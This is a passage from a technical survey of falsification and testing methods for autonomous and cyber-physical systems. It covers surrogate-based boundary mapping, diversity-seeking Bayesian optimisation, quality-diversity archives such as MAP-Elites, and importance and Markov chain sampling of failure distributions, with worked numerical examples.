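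The estimates may be high because Part-X counts an input as failing if the lower end of its predicted range is below zero, so an uncertain surrogate inflates the estimated share of failing inputs. The bounds may also be too narrow, because Pedrielli and colleagues calculated theirs from the spread between repeated runs, which doesn't reflect an error common to all the runs. On one mathematical test function, their runs all gave almost exactly 17.67%, while 150,000 random points gave 17.03%, a gap too large to be due to chance.

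Pedrielli and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of a box can have the wrong label. If a box contains n simulations, then with probability at least 1 − α the mislabelled share is at most

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

where p is a probability taken from the surrogate. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the limit is 53% for 20 simulations and 1.9% for 1,000. A box with few simulations therefore has almost no guarantee. The proof also assumes that the kernel's settings are known, whereas in practice Part-X estimates them from the data.

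Mapping the boundary takes far more simulations than finding one failure. Part-X found its first violation of AT2 after 6.7 simulations on average, but was allowed 2,000 for the whole map. Its own calculations also took almost half of the running time on AT2.

### Keeping new failures away from old ones

A tester who wants examples rather than a map can change the acquisition function so that it favours inputs far from known failures. One simple form is

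P(x) · (1 − exp(−d(x)² / 2r²)),

where P(x) is the surrogate's chance of a violation at x, d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest known failure, and r sets how far the penalty reaches. The second factor is zero at a known failure and close to 1 far away.

In the earlier example, an input near failure A was almost certain to fail, and an input in a little-explored area had a 16% chance of failing. Suppose the first is 0.1 away from A and the second is 1 away. With r = 0.5, they score 0.02 and 0.14, so the program tests the second. With r = 0.1, they score 0.39 and 0.16, so it tests the first. If r is too large, the program may miss a different kind of failure caused by inputs similar to A's.

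Maus and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization*, use a minimum distance instead of a gradual penalty. The first solution is the best overall, and each later one is the best among those at least a set distance from all earlier ones. Their method, ROBOT, searches for all the solutions together and, like TuRBO, works in local regions, so it can handle problems with many input variables.

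Maus and colleagues report "virtually no loss in efficiency" compared with finding a single solution. Their tests included drug discovery. Falsification could lose more efficiency, because finding one violation may take only a handful of simulations, far fewer than finding the best molecule.

ROBOT lets the user choose the distance measure. For molecules, Maus and colleagues used a standard comparison of chemical structure. Driving tests have no equally established measure, and with a poor one, similar failures can count as different. For example, the two full-throttle drives described earlier are 141 units apart, so they would meet a required distance of 100 between inputs even though they violate AT1 in the same way.

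The tester could compare the speed curves over the first 20 seconds instead, but these are only available after a simulation. The program would have to predict the curves with another surrogate, or run each test and discard it if its curve was too similar to earlier ones, even though discarded tests also use up the simulation budget.

Constraint active search, which Malkomes and colleagues introduced in 2021, is meant to cover a whole region of acceptable designs. According to *Achieving Diversity in Objective Space for Sample-efficient Search of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023), its acquisition function favours designs that probably meet the user's constraints but differ enough from the acceptable designs already found. A falsifier could use this method with "robustness below zero" as the constraint.

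*Bayesian Active Search on Parameter Space* (2024), which applies the method to particle physics, gives the formula. Each tested input x covers all inputs within a radius r of it. If N is the area covered by all the tests so far and S is the region of interest, the method tries to increase

Vol(N ∩ S),

the volume of S that the tests have covered. Since S is unknown, the program uses the surrogate to calculate the expected increase for each candidate.

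Suppose a system has one input between 0 and 10, the radius is 1, and a test at 3 has already failed, covering the inputs from 2 to 4. The surrogate gives each input from 4 to 5 a 100% chance of failing and each input from 7 to 9 a 16% chance. A test at 4 would add one unit of failing inputs, while a test at 8 would add an expected 0.32 units, so the program tests 4 first. If the surrogate then predicts no failures just beyond 5, the program tests 8 next.

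Constraint active search therefore tests throughout a known failing region before searching elsewhere. This works with a few inputs but can use up the test budget with many. If a round region has twice the radius that each test covers, covering it takes at least 2ⁿ tests with n inputs, which is 8 tests for three inputs and 1,024 for ten. Increasing the radius each test covers reduces the number of tests but makes it easier to miss a small failing region.

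*Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026) measures coverage in the space of results instead of inputs, so it doesn't reward input changes that have no effect on the results. In falsification, this would help only if the results included more than one robustness value, since two very different crashes can have the same robustness value.

### BEACON and the number of counterexamples

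*BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) combines Bayesian optimisation with the evolutionary method CMA-ES. It starts with 20 random simulations and selects the five with the lowest robustness. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each input across those five, and searches next within one standard deviation of the mean.

Bayesian optimisation then chooses 20 simulations inside the zone using the lower confidence bound. The best five of these define the next zone. If two zones fail to lower the minimum robustness, BEACON moves to an unexplored part of the input space.

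Yancosek and Baheri tested it on five systems, with 150 repeated searches for each budget. Unlike the competition, they counted all the violations in a search. The table gives average numbers of counterexamples, calculated from the published rates:

| System | BEACON, 100 simulations | Plain Bayesian optimisation, 100 | BEACON, 500 simulations | Plain Bayesian optimisation, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
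| Mountain car | 75 | 52 | 416 | 404 |
| Automatic transmission | 75 | 53 | 373 | 429 |
| Magnet controller | 85 | 80 | 422 | 376 |
| F-16 | 90 | 77 | 433 | 407 |
| Air-to-fuel ratio | 15 | 16 | 78 | 75 |

BEACON's advantage is clearest with small budgets. On the transmission, plain Bayesian optimisation found more counterexamples than BEACON with both 300 and 500 simulations. CMA-ES had the highest rate of violations on three systems, but it used about 1,200 to 14,400 simulations per search.

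These counts don't measure variety. A program that kept rerunning one failing input would find almost 100 counterexamples in 100 simulations. BEACON's zones close in on the five lowest scores, so many of its counterexamples may be near-copies. Only the move to a new area after two unsuccessful zones reduces this risk. Yancosek and Baheri did not measure how much the failures differed.

Failures may also have been easy to find, because the F-16 test allowed starting altitudes as low as 900 feet, while the other F-16 tests started at 2,300 feet or more. Without results for random search, it is hard to know how much either method helped. BEACON doesn't need extra simulations or a definition of "different", but for that reason its hundreds of counterexamples may all belong to one failure mode.

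### Using a cheaper paired system

The multi-fidelity methods described earlier use a simple simulator to reduce the number of runs needed on a detailed one. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy system to find many different failures in a target system that is harder to test. The target can be a real robot and the proxy its simulator.

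Their method picks tests for the target in batches. It groups the scenarios already tested into clusters and gives each untried scenario a novelty score, which is high if the scenario is far from every cluster or between clusters. From the most novel scenarios, it keeps those it predicts will fail on the target. It then sorts these into as many groups as there are tests in the batch and runs one scenario from each group.

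The method predicts failures by combining a surrogate of the target with results from the proxy. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average danger score of 0.50 for a sample of scenarios near the candidate, and the proxy averages 0.40 on the same sample. The proxy averages 0.60 on a larger sample from the same neighbourhood, so the first sample was probably milder than the neighbourhood as a whole. The method therefore raises its prediction by β times the difference between the proxy's two averages, which is 0.20. With β = 0.5, the prediction becomes 0.60. The value of β depends on how closely the proxy's results follow the surrogate's predictions, and the method ignores the proxy when β is zero.

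Parashar and colleagues tested four pairs of systems:

- **nuPlan:** a driving planner, with recorded playback as the proxy and interactive simulation as the target. The list for each scenario has 384 numbers.
- **SIMPLER:** a robot arm that grasps a can, in two simulators with different visual settings. The list has 19 numbers.
- **Quadruped:** a real four-legged robot that follows speed commands, with a simulator as the proxy. The list has three numbers.
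- **KITTI:** a system that detects vehicles in real driving images, with synthetic copies of the scenes as the proxy.

On nuPlan, 32% of the method's 170 target tests were failures, compared with 21% to 23% for random sampling, depending on how severe a failure had to be. On the real robot, 60% of its 30 tests were failures, compared with 50% for BAMS, an earlier method with a Gaussian process surrogate. The rates for severe failures were 20% for the method and zero for BAMS. Parashar and colleagues found that BAMS tended to concentrate around failures from its early tests. This is direct evidence that a search with a Gaussian process can narrow, but it comes from only two repetitions.

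They tested their own method without the novelty score. On SIMPLER, this version concentrated on a narrow failure region and did about as well as random sampling. Each SIMPLER test only returns success or failure, so the surrogate depended heavily on the few failures in the initial tests. On nuPlan, the same version repeatedly sampled the same failures. The novelty score largely prevented this problem. The surrogate was a neural network, so the problem isn't limited to Gaussian processes.

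KITTI shows what each part of the method contributes. Spread is the average squared distance between pairs of failing scenarios:

| Version | Failures among tests | Severe failures among tests | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Novelty score only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| No novelty score | 30% | 2% | 0.60 |
| No novelty score or grouping | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| No proxy, same number of predictions | 14% | 2% | 0.79 |

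The versions without a novelty score found more failures, but the failures were closer together. Choosing only for novelty gave the largest spread and the fewest failures. Average distance can be high even when a set contains duplicates, so the spread doesn't show how many failure modes each version found. The differences in severe failures are too small to mean much.

The proxy raised the share of failures on KITTI from 14% to 24%. On nuPlan, removing the proxy raised the share slightly, from 32% to 35%, though the failures were a little less spread out. The proxy's results on nuPlan hardly matched the surrogate's predictions in the failing regions. A proxy is therefore useful only if it tends to fail in the same places as the system it stands in for.

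The extra computing can be considerable. For the 30 tests on the real robot, the researchers ran 2,000 simulations of about two seconds each, which took just over an hour in total. That is worthwhile if each real test risks damage. On SIMPLER, each proxy run took 83 seconds, so they used only 110.

The method uses distance to form clusters, measure novelty and choose neighbours for the prediction. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a description of scenarios in which closeness and diversity are meaningful. When an encoder describes each scenario with 384 numbers, a tester can't easily check whether two distant scenarios would fail for different reasons.

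### Letting a language model propose tests

A language model can use general knowledge to suggest combinations of conditions, such as low light with heavy rain. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) combines a language model with Gaussian processes to find the conditions under which an image-recognition system stops being reliable.

The tester supplies categories, such as weather and season, and a list of keywords for each. The language model picks one keyword per category, and a program turns this description into an image or video for the system under test. AutoODD converts each keyword into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings. A separate Gaussian process for each category learns which keywords tend to cause failures. In a set fraction of tests, the Gaussian processes override the language model's choice.

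In the first experiment, the system under test had to recognise ten digits in ten colours, 100 combinations in all. Martin and colleagues created failures by leaving one digit, one colour or ten random combinations out of its training data. AutoODD found failures faster when they shared a digit or colour than when they were scattered. This is probably partly because it uses separate surrogates for digits and colours, which can't represent a failure that occurs only when a particular digit has a particular colour.

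The second experiment used AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft from camera images. Five categories, such as cloud cover and background, gave 1,440 combinations. AutoODD found many more failures when the Gaussian processes sometimes overrode the language model than when they never did. Martin and colleagues explain that without the override, the search could miss failures unrelated to the pattern it had already found.

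Giving the language model direct access to the surrogate's uncertainty worked worse than overriding the model's choices. The model was inconsistent in how it chose which inputs to check, and it sometimes repeated tests. In the smaller experiment, random overrides did about as well as those informed by the surrogate, so the surrogate was useful mainly in the larger input space.

AutoODD's surrogates learn from the tests themselves, so training them needs no extra runs. However, AutoODD measures distance between the meanings of words, and two kinds of weather with similar names could affect a camera very differently. Martin and colleagues found that the digits were closer together in the embedding than the colours were, which affected how quickly the search found each kind of failure.

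The language model also had to choose from the tester's keywords, so it could combine them in unusual ways but could not propose a new condition. For example, AutoODD could not test smoke if the list had no entry for it. Martin and colleagues plan to remove this restriction in later work.

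## Keeping an archive of different failures

A distance penalty keeps new failures away from old ones, but the tester has to decide how far apart they must be. Quality-diversity search instead sorts runs into a grid of cells, based on a few features that the tester chooses, such as the car's speed at the most dangerous moment. It keeps the worst run found in each cell and uses these runs to create the next tests. The SBFT competitions used such a grid to score variety after a search had ended.

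### How MAP-Elites works

The standard method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015. Applied to falsification, it works as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of random tests.
2. Calculate the robustness and the features of each run, and find the cell it belongs to.
3. Store the test if its cell is empty or if its robustness is lower than that of the test already there. Otherwise, discard it.
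4. Pick a stored test at random, change its numbers slightly and simulate the new version.
5. Go back to step 2 with this result, until the simulation budget runs out.

Suppose a car must stay at least 1 metre from a pedestrian. The features are the car's speed when the two are closest (slow or fast) and the pedestrian's position in the lane (left or right), which gives four cells. Six tests might go like this:

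| Test | Origin | Cell | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random | fast, left | +0.5 | stored |
| 2 | random | slow, left | +1.2 | stored |
| 3 | changed copy of test 1 | fast, left | −0.3 | replaces test 1 |
| 4 | changed copy of test 3 | fast, right | +0.8 | stored |
| 5 | changed copy of test 4 | fast, right | −0.1 | replaces test 4 |
| 6 | changed copy of test 3 | fast, left | −0.2 | discarded |

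Test 4 was much safer than test 3, so a search for the lowest robustness would not have favoured it. MAP-Elites stored it because its cell was empty, and a small change then turned it into a second violation.

Test 6 was also a violation, but the program discarded it because test 3 was worse. If the two had different causes, the archive has lost one of them. Three of the four cells are now full, but only two contain a violation, so the number of filled cells is not a count of failures.

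### The robot arm that stopped at the wrong bottle

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used MAP-Elites to test a robot arm under shared control. A user steers the arm towards a bottle with a joystick, while the software guesses which bottle the user wants and helps the arm get there. Each test specified the positions of two or three bottles and five sideways errors of up to 5 centimetres in the user's path. The score was the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, capped at 10 seconds.

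The features were the distance between bottles and either the total size of the user's errors or an estimate of how rational the user's steering was. This gave about 2,500 cells. The researchers compared MAP-Elites with random search and CMA-ES, running each five times with 10,000 simulations per run. The table shows the average share of cells filled:

| Features | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
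|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance and user error, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance and user error, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

CMA-ES concentrated on the highest scores, as it is designed to do. With two bottles and user error as the feature, its stored runs took about 7.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 for MAP-Elites (calculated from the published totals). Many of the cells that MAP-Elites filled must therefore hold runs in which the arm succeeded.

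Random search did poorly because random inputs don't produce evenly spread features. For a nearly perfect user, all five errors must be close to zero at once. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between -5 and 5 centimetres, their combined size is below 1 centimetre in only about one test in 19,000. More than half of all runs of 10,000 random tests would include no such user.

In the most surprising failure, one bottle stood directly behind the other, and the arm stopped at the front one even though the user was steering almost perfectly towards the back one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also reproduced some of the failures on a real robot.

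### Archives with surrogates and gradients

Running ten thousand simulations is practical when each lasts a few seconds and 100 can run at once, as they did here. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews later work by the same group to make the search more efficient. One method, CMA-ME, replaces the random changes of MAP-Elites with CMA-ES, modified to rank each test by how much it improves the archive. A new collision in a cell that already holds one therefore counts as an improvement only if it is worse than the stored one.

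This rule gives no direction when many failures have the same score, for example because the arm ran out of time. A later version, CMA-MAE, gives each cell a threshold that rises gradually. Suppose five tests in a row land in the same cell and all score 100. Under CMA-ME, their improvements would be 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Under CMA-MAE, if the threshold moves halfway to the new score each time, they would be 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. The search can therefore spend longer in a promising cell, and where all scores are equal it moves towards cells it has visited less often.

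Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, added a neural network that predicts the score and the features. The program first fills a temporary archive with tests, using only the network's predictions. It then simulates a selection of those tests, stores the results in the real archive and retrains the network on them. Because the network is differentiable, the program can also use its gradients to work out how to change the inputs to raise the score or move a test into another cell.

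The researchers compared versions with and without gradients against methods that had no surrogate, again with 10,000 simulations. They used the joystick task and a task in which a person and a robot label and stamp packages in a shared workspace, which they ran with two sets of features. They measured each method by the sum of the scores in all cells, which is higher when more cells are filled and when the failures are more severe.

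Both surrogate versions beat MAP-Elites on the joystick task. On the package task, they beat it with one set of features and showed no significant difference with the other. Using gradients improved results on the joystick task, but on the package task it worsened them with one set of features and made no significant difference with the other.

The surrogate saved time only in the package task, where a simulation takes a couple of minutes. In the joystick task, the extra computation made the search slower overall. But the surrogate versions found failures with nearly perfect users and widely separated bottles, where MAP-Elites had found none. So a cell may still contain failures even if every stored run in it is safe.

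### Archives of driving, drone and terrain tests

*CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) started from recorded 15-second traffic situations and changed the steering and acceleration of one nearby vehicle. It divided its archive into 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 cells, based on the size of the steering changes, the time of impact and the direction from which the vehicle hit the car under test. When the search stopped making progress, it restarted from stored tests, favouring those with empty cells around them.

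CaDRE filled between 54% and 57% of the cells in three traffic situations, while none of the five other methods filled more than 29%. The comparison favours CaDRE because only CaDRE was designed to fill these cells. CaDRE's total score in the lane-change situation was about 1,375. A collision scores 1 and a near miss scores less, so at most about 1,375 of the 4,000 cells can contain a collision.

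Even those collisions may have few causes. The simulated driver brakes and swerves only for vehicles within 5 metres in the quarter-circle ahead. Collisions at 100 and 120 degrees from straight ahead fall into different cells, but the driver may have ignored both vehicles for the same reason, that they were outside this area.

The more recent drone-testing tool by Shrinah and colleagues keeps a list of fixed size instead of a grid. In its first 100 rounds, it fills the list with tests that the surrogate predicts will bring the drone close to an obstacle. In the next 100, it tries replacing a test on the list with each new critical one, and keeps whichever list is the most varied. It measures variety by comparing the obstacles rather than the flights, which may partly explain why it scored highly for input diversity but not for output diversity.

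*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) evolves terrains on which walking robots fail, and notes that such searches often need a lot of computation.

### Diversity as a second objective

A program can also reward variety without using cells. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) presented AmbieGen in *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems*. AmbieGen evolves tests with two objectives. The first is how far the system departs from its expected behaviour, which AmbieGen estimates with a simplified model. The second is how much a test differs from its parent, the earlier test it was made from. The algorithm, NSGA-II, favours tests that no other test beats on both objectives.

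For roads, AmbieGen compares the segments. If a parent and its child each have five segments and share four, they have six different segments in total, and the distance is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. Two children of different parents could still be almost identical, because AmbieGen doesn't compare them with each other.

Humeniuk and colleagues tested AmbieGen on a thermostat, a mobile robot and a car's lane-keeping system, with 30 runs of each method. In all three cases, the final tests were more varied with two objectives than with one. This was partly to be expected, because the comparison measured variety with the same distance that AmbieGen was maximising. For the robot, the most severe test found was about 10% less severe with two objectives than with one.

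On the full simulators, AmbieGen found nine robot failures in two hours, compared with two for random search. It found about 14 lane-keeping failures, significantly more than random search, but they were no more varied (p = 0.91). This result doesn't support the abstract's claim that AmbieGen finds more diverse faults.

Evolutionary search that doesn't reward variety also has a mixed record. In *Dynasto*, it performed about as well as random search. In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), a driving study, a genetic algorithm gave limited coverage of the road map and limited diversity.

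### DiCriTest and the spread of failures

*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) divides the space of inputs into boxes instead of dividing behaviour into cells. As long as recent tests produce enough failures, the program makes small changes to earlier tests. When the failure rate drops, it moves to boxes it has never tried, often ones next to boxes with many failures. It also stores tests whose trajectories are unlike those seen before.

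They compared DiCriTest with random testing and with MDPFuzz, an earlier tool that also changes stored tests but has no such switch. For the two driving agents, they compared it only with MDPFuzz. Coverage in the table is the number of boxes with failures. The published formula counts every tested box, but the description and the numbers fit a count of only those with failures. The trajectory measure is the average probability density of the trajectories under a model of past ones, so lower values mean more varied behaviour.

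| System | Coverage: random / MDPFuzz / DiCriTest | Trajectory measure: random / MDPFuzz / DiCriTest |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 303 / 98 / 135 | 0.00000014 / 0.0055 / 0.0041 |
| Cooperating robots | 783 / 473 / 645 | 0.000049 / 0.011 / 0.000059 |
| Two-legged walker | 110 / 123 / 151 | 0.15 / 0.19 / 0.25 |
| Driving agent, reinforcement learning | – / 9 / 42 | – / 0.0000000028 / 0.000011 |
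| Driving agent, imitation learning | – / 14 / 67 | – / 0.0000000023 / 0.00000000007 |

DiCriTest had better coverage and found more failures than MDPFuzz on all five systems. But random testing reached more boxes than either on two of the three systems where the researchers tried it. On the aircraft system, DiCriTest found 973 failures in 135 boxes, while random testing found about 360 in 303 boxes. Fewer failures in more boxes are probably more useful to an engineer who wants to know where the system fails, although Chu and colleagues object that random testing finds the fewest failures.

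The ranking of the methods changes again when they are compared by behaviour. On the driving agent trained by reinforcement learning, DiCriTest reached more than four times as many boxes as MDPFuzz but did about 4,000 times worse on the trajectory measure. Chu and colleagues say this is because tests from different boxes led to similar failures.

### Whether a full cell means a new fault

An archive based on behaviour would also put similar failures in separate cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed two failures from different parts of their archive. In one, the user steered badly, and in the other, the user steered almost perfectly but the bottles stood in a line. Both failures came from the same cost function, which made the software too confident about any bottle the arm came close to. Removing one term from this function fixed both.

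An archive can still make causes easier to find, because it shows which conditions the failures share. It can also reveal faults in the test. In the package task, Bhatt and colleagues found that some failures came from errors in their simulation. For example, the simulated arm couldn't reach some package positions that the real arm could.

The tester has to choose the features before the search, as well as the input ranges. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes choosing the features, score and success condition as the main difficulty in designing such a search. Its method tries many sampled combinations instead of relying on an expert, although it looks for robot skills rather than failures.

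A search can find a failure even when its features are poorly chosen. None of the features in the joystick study measured whether the bottles stood in a line, yet the search found that failure. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest studying the failures found with a first set of features, then adding new features based on them. For example, a second search could use the alignment of the bottles. New features still wouldn't reveal failures that the inputs can't represent, and CaDRE's inputs, for instance, change only one vehicle at a time.

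The archive quickly becomes too large as features are added. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. A program can instead spread a fixed number of cells over the space, but Nikolaidis warns that the cells then become so large that new tests may all fall into the same one. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) lists other problems for grids, such as features with no upper limit and gaps that no test can reach, and proposes a different way for stored solutions to compete.

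### Bayesian archives

*BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (Kent, Gaier and colleagues, 2023) combines an archive with Gaussian processes for use with slow simulations. An earlier method, SAIL, predicted the score with a Gaussian process but needed features that it could calculate without a simulation. Its successor, SPHEN, also predicted the features but did not account for the uncertainty in those predictions.

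BOP-Elites takes this uncertainty into account. It fits one Gaussian process to the score and one to each feature, then simulates the input x with the highest value of

Σ P(x falls in cell c) · EI_c(x),

where the sum is over all cells and EI_c is the expected improvement on the test stored in cell c. An empty cell counts as a score of zero.

Suppose danger runs from 0 to 10, cell A holds a test that scores 8, and cell B is empty, which counts as a score of 0. One candidate has a predicted score of 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1 and is certain to fall in A. Its expected improvement is 0.70. Another has a predicted score of 6 with the same standard deviation, and has a 70% chance of falling in A and a 30% chance of falling in B. Its expected improvement is 0.008 in A and 6 in B, which averages to 0.7 × 0.008 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.81, so BOP-Elites simulates the second candidate. Ordinary expected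 improvement would compare both with the best score of 8 and choose the first.

The rule needs a score that is never negative, so a falsifier would have to convert robustness, for example by subtracting it from its largest possible value. Cells that no test can reach stay empty, so an input that seems to have a 30% chance of landing in one will keep looking attractive. BOP-Elites therefore ignores a cell when the input's chance of landing in it is below a cutoff, which tends to rise as the surrogate improves.

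Kent and colleagues report that BOP-Elites significantly outperformed MAP-Elites, SAIL and SPHEN on their benchmarks, which included artificial functions with ten inputs. They gave BOP-Elites 1,000 simulations for a grid of 100 cells and 1,250 for a grid of 625. They put its limit at about 20 inputs, half as many as the chasing cars problem has in the fixed format.

Each simulation can fill only one cell, so filling 625 cells takes at least 625 simulations. If each simulation takes an hour, that is 26 days on one machine. BOP-Elites used 1,250 simulations, which would take 52 days. On a grid of 2,500 cells, 1,250 simulations were too few to produce a good archive.

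To get around this, Kent and colleagues propose filling a coarse grid and then using the surrogates to predict the worst test in each cell of a finer one. A falsifier would still have to simulate any predicted violation before reporting it, but it could choose which of the finer cells to simulate.

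## Sampling from the distribution of failures

Sampling methods use a probability model instead of the features that a tester picks in advance for an archive. The model gives the likelihood of each disturbance the system might meet, such as a sequence of errors in a car's position sensor. The methods try to draw failures at random in proportion to that likelihood. A large enough set of draws then contains each kind of failure about as often as it would occur in use, and the tester needs no rule for how different two failures must be.

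### The failure distribution

Let x be the list of disturbances in one run and p(x) its probability density. The target is

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P_F if x causes a failure, and 0 if it doesn't,

where P_F, the failure probability, is the chance that a disturbance drawn from p causes a failure. Dividing by P_F makes the probabilities of all the failures add up to 1. When all inputs are equally likely, P_F is the share that Part-X estimates.

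In the earlier example, where 9% of random tests cause failure A and 1% cause failure B, A has a probability of 90% in the failure distribution and B has a probability of 10%. Fifty independent draws from this distribution would have only a 0.5% chance of missing B.

An ordinary optimiser returns one point from the distribution of failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy problem with two disturbances, a and b, each with a standard normal distribution. The system fails when b is at least 3 and a is either at least 3 or at most −3, so there are two equally likely failure regions. The robustness is 3 minus the smaller of |a| and b.

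A search for the lowest robustness makes both numbers as large as it can. The point (4, 4) has a lower robustness than (3, 3) but is about 1,100 times less likely. A search for the most likely failure stops at (3, 3) or (−3, 3), whichever it reaches first. It may simulate other failures before it stops, but how often each kind appears depends on the route it takes.

Monte Carlo sampling, the simplest way to sample the failure distribution, draws disturbances from p, simulates them all and keeps those that cause failures. It is exact but slow. In the toy problem, only about 3.6 of every million draws cause a failure, so collecting 1,000 failures would take about 275 million draws.

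### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution q that produces failures more often than p does. It corrects for the change by weighting each draw by p(x)/q(x). The estimate of P_F is the average weight over all draws, with safe draws counted as zero.

Suppose x is drawn from a standard normal distribution p, and the system fails when x is above 4. Random sampling from p finds about one failure in 32,000 draws. If we sample instead from q, a normal distribution centred on 4 with the same spread, half the draws fail. Each draw has weight p(x)/q(x) = e^(8−4x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5, so failures less likely under p count for less.

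The proposal has to cover every place where the system fails, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out. Suppose the system also fails below −4, which doubles P_F. The proposal is positive there, so the method is still correct in theory, but each draw has only about a 6 in 10^16 chance of landing there. In practice, every run would estimate P_F at half its true value, and the tester would have no warning because the runs would agree.

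The cross-entropy method learns the proposal from the simulations:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, usually a normal distribution, and simulate them.
2. Keep the share with the lowest robustness.
3. Fit the proposal to these inputs, weighted by p(x)/q(x).
4. Repeat until the inputs it keeps are failures.

On the toy problem, a single normal distribution fitted to both failure regions is centred between them, and about 64% of its draws fall between a = −3 and a = 3, where nothing fails. If the first low scores happen to come mostly from one side, the proposal moves to that side and later batches rarely include samples from the other.

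A mixture of several normal distributions can cover several failure regions, but it can also miss one. In a test with three regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that a mixture with light tails, which rarely produces values far from its centres, missed the third region and gave a biased estimate of the failure probability. The paper proposes sampling from a distribution with heavier tails. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes the same difficulty with disconnected regions, and adds that the computation often becomes large above about 20 inputs.

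Long runs are also difficult, because every time step adds new disturbances to the list. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let the proposal distribution depend on the system's current state, so the error it adds to a sensor can differ when, for example, another car is close. They report more accurate failure probabilities than Monte Carlo and earlier importance sampling methods on four systems.

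A Gaussian process can also help choose the proposal. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses acquisition functions on a surrogate to pick the simulations, then weights the results to estimate P_F.

### Markov chains and gradients

Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't need a proposal distribution that covers all the failures at once. It starts at one input and tries a small random change. If the new input has a higher target density, the chain moves there. If the density is, say, a third as high, the chain moves with probability one third and otherwise stays. Over a long run, it visits inputs in proportion to their density. Only ratios of densities matter, so P_F cancels out and its value isn't needed.

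The failure distribution is zero at every safe input, so a Markov chain that starts at one has nothing to guide it towards a failure. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) replace this hard cutoff with a penalty that grows with the distance to failure. They then sample with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the density and can take long steps even when there are hundreds of disturbances.

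Their example shows why one chain isn't enough. A number s is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if s is above 5 or below −5. With their mildest recommended penalty (a variance of 0.1), the density the chain samples from is about 10^49 times lower at s = 0 than at s = 5, so a chain on one side would practically never cross to the other. They therefore ran 10 to 30 chains from different starting points.

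Running several chains from different starting points makes it easier to find several kinds of failure, but if the chains never move between failure regions, the number of samples from each region depends on where the chains started. Ten chains might split evenly between two regions even if one is ten times as likely as the other, so the samples would reveal both kinds of failure but not how common each is.

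The table gives the share of samples that failed on three systems. Particle Gibbs is another Markov chain method, which doesn't use gradients.

| System | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Particle Gibbs | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural network controller | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander with noisy sensors | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

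Delecki and colleagues also measured how much of the disturbance space lay close to a failure. On the pendulum, this score was 0.75 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.024 for Monte Carlo, partly because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found about 9,800 failures and Monte Carlo only about 30. The car test gives clearer evidence of variety, because the two other methods found only collisions caused by sensor errors, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also found some in which the pedestrian changed speed. In extreme cases, the car had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it.

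The method needs gradients through both the simulator and the controller, so it doesn't work with a black box.

### Sampling failures and repairs in turn

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, use similar sampling to improve a design as well as test it. Their program alternates between two steps. It first samples designs that have a low cost against the current set of failures, where the cost measures how badly the system does. It then picks the best design and samples new disturbances y for it, with density proportional to

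p(y) · e^(λJ(y)),

where J is the cost. The exponent λ rises from near 0 to 1 over the rounds. A disturbance with a cost of 10 has 2.7 times the weight of an equally likely one with a cost of 0 when λ is 0.1, and 22,000 times the weight when λ is 1. At first the samples can therefore move easily between separate regions. Unlike the failure distribution, this target favours severe failures over mild ones.

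Dawson and Fan compared the method with training on random disturbances and with gradient descent, which improves each disturbance from its starting point. They tested each final design on 100,000 random disturbances. In a drone formation and a power grid, the designs produced by the other two methods falsely appeared to have overcome all the predicted failures, but the random tests still included a long tail of bad outcomes. The sampled failures accurately represented the worst cases. The comparison measured how severe the predicted failures were, not how much they differed.

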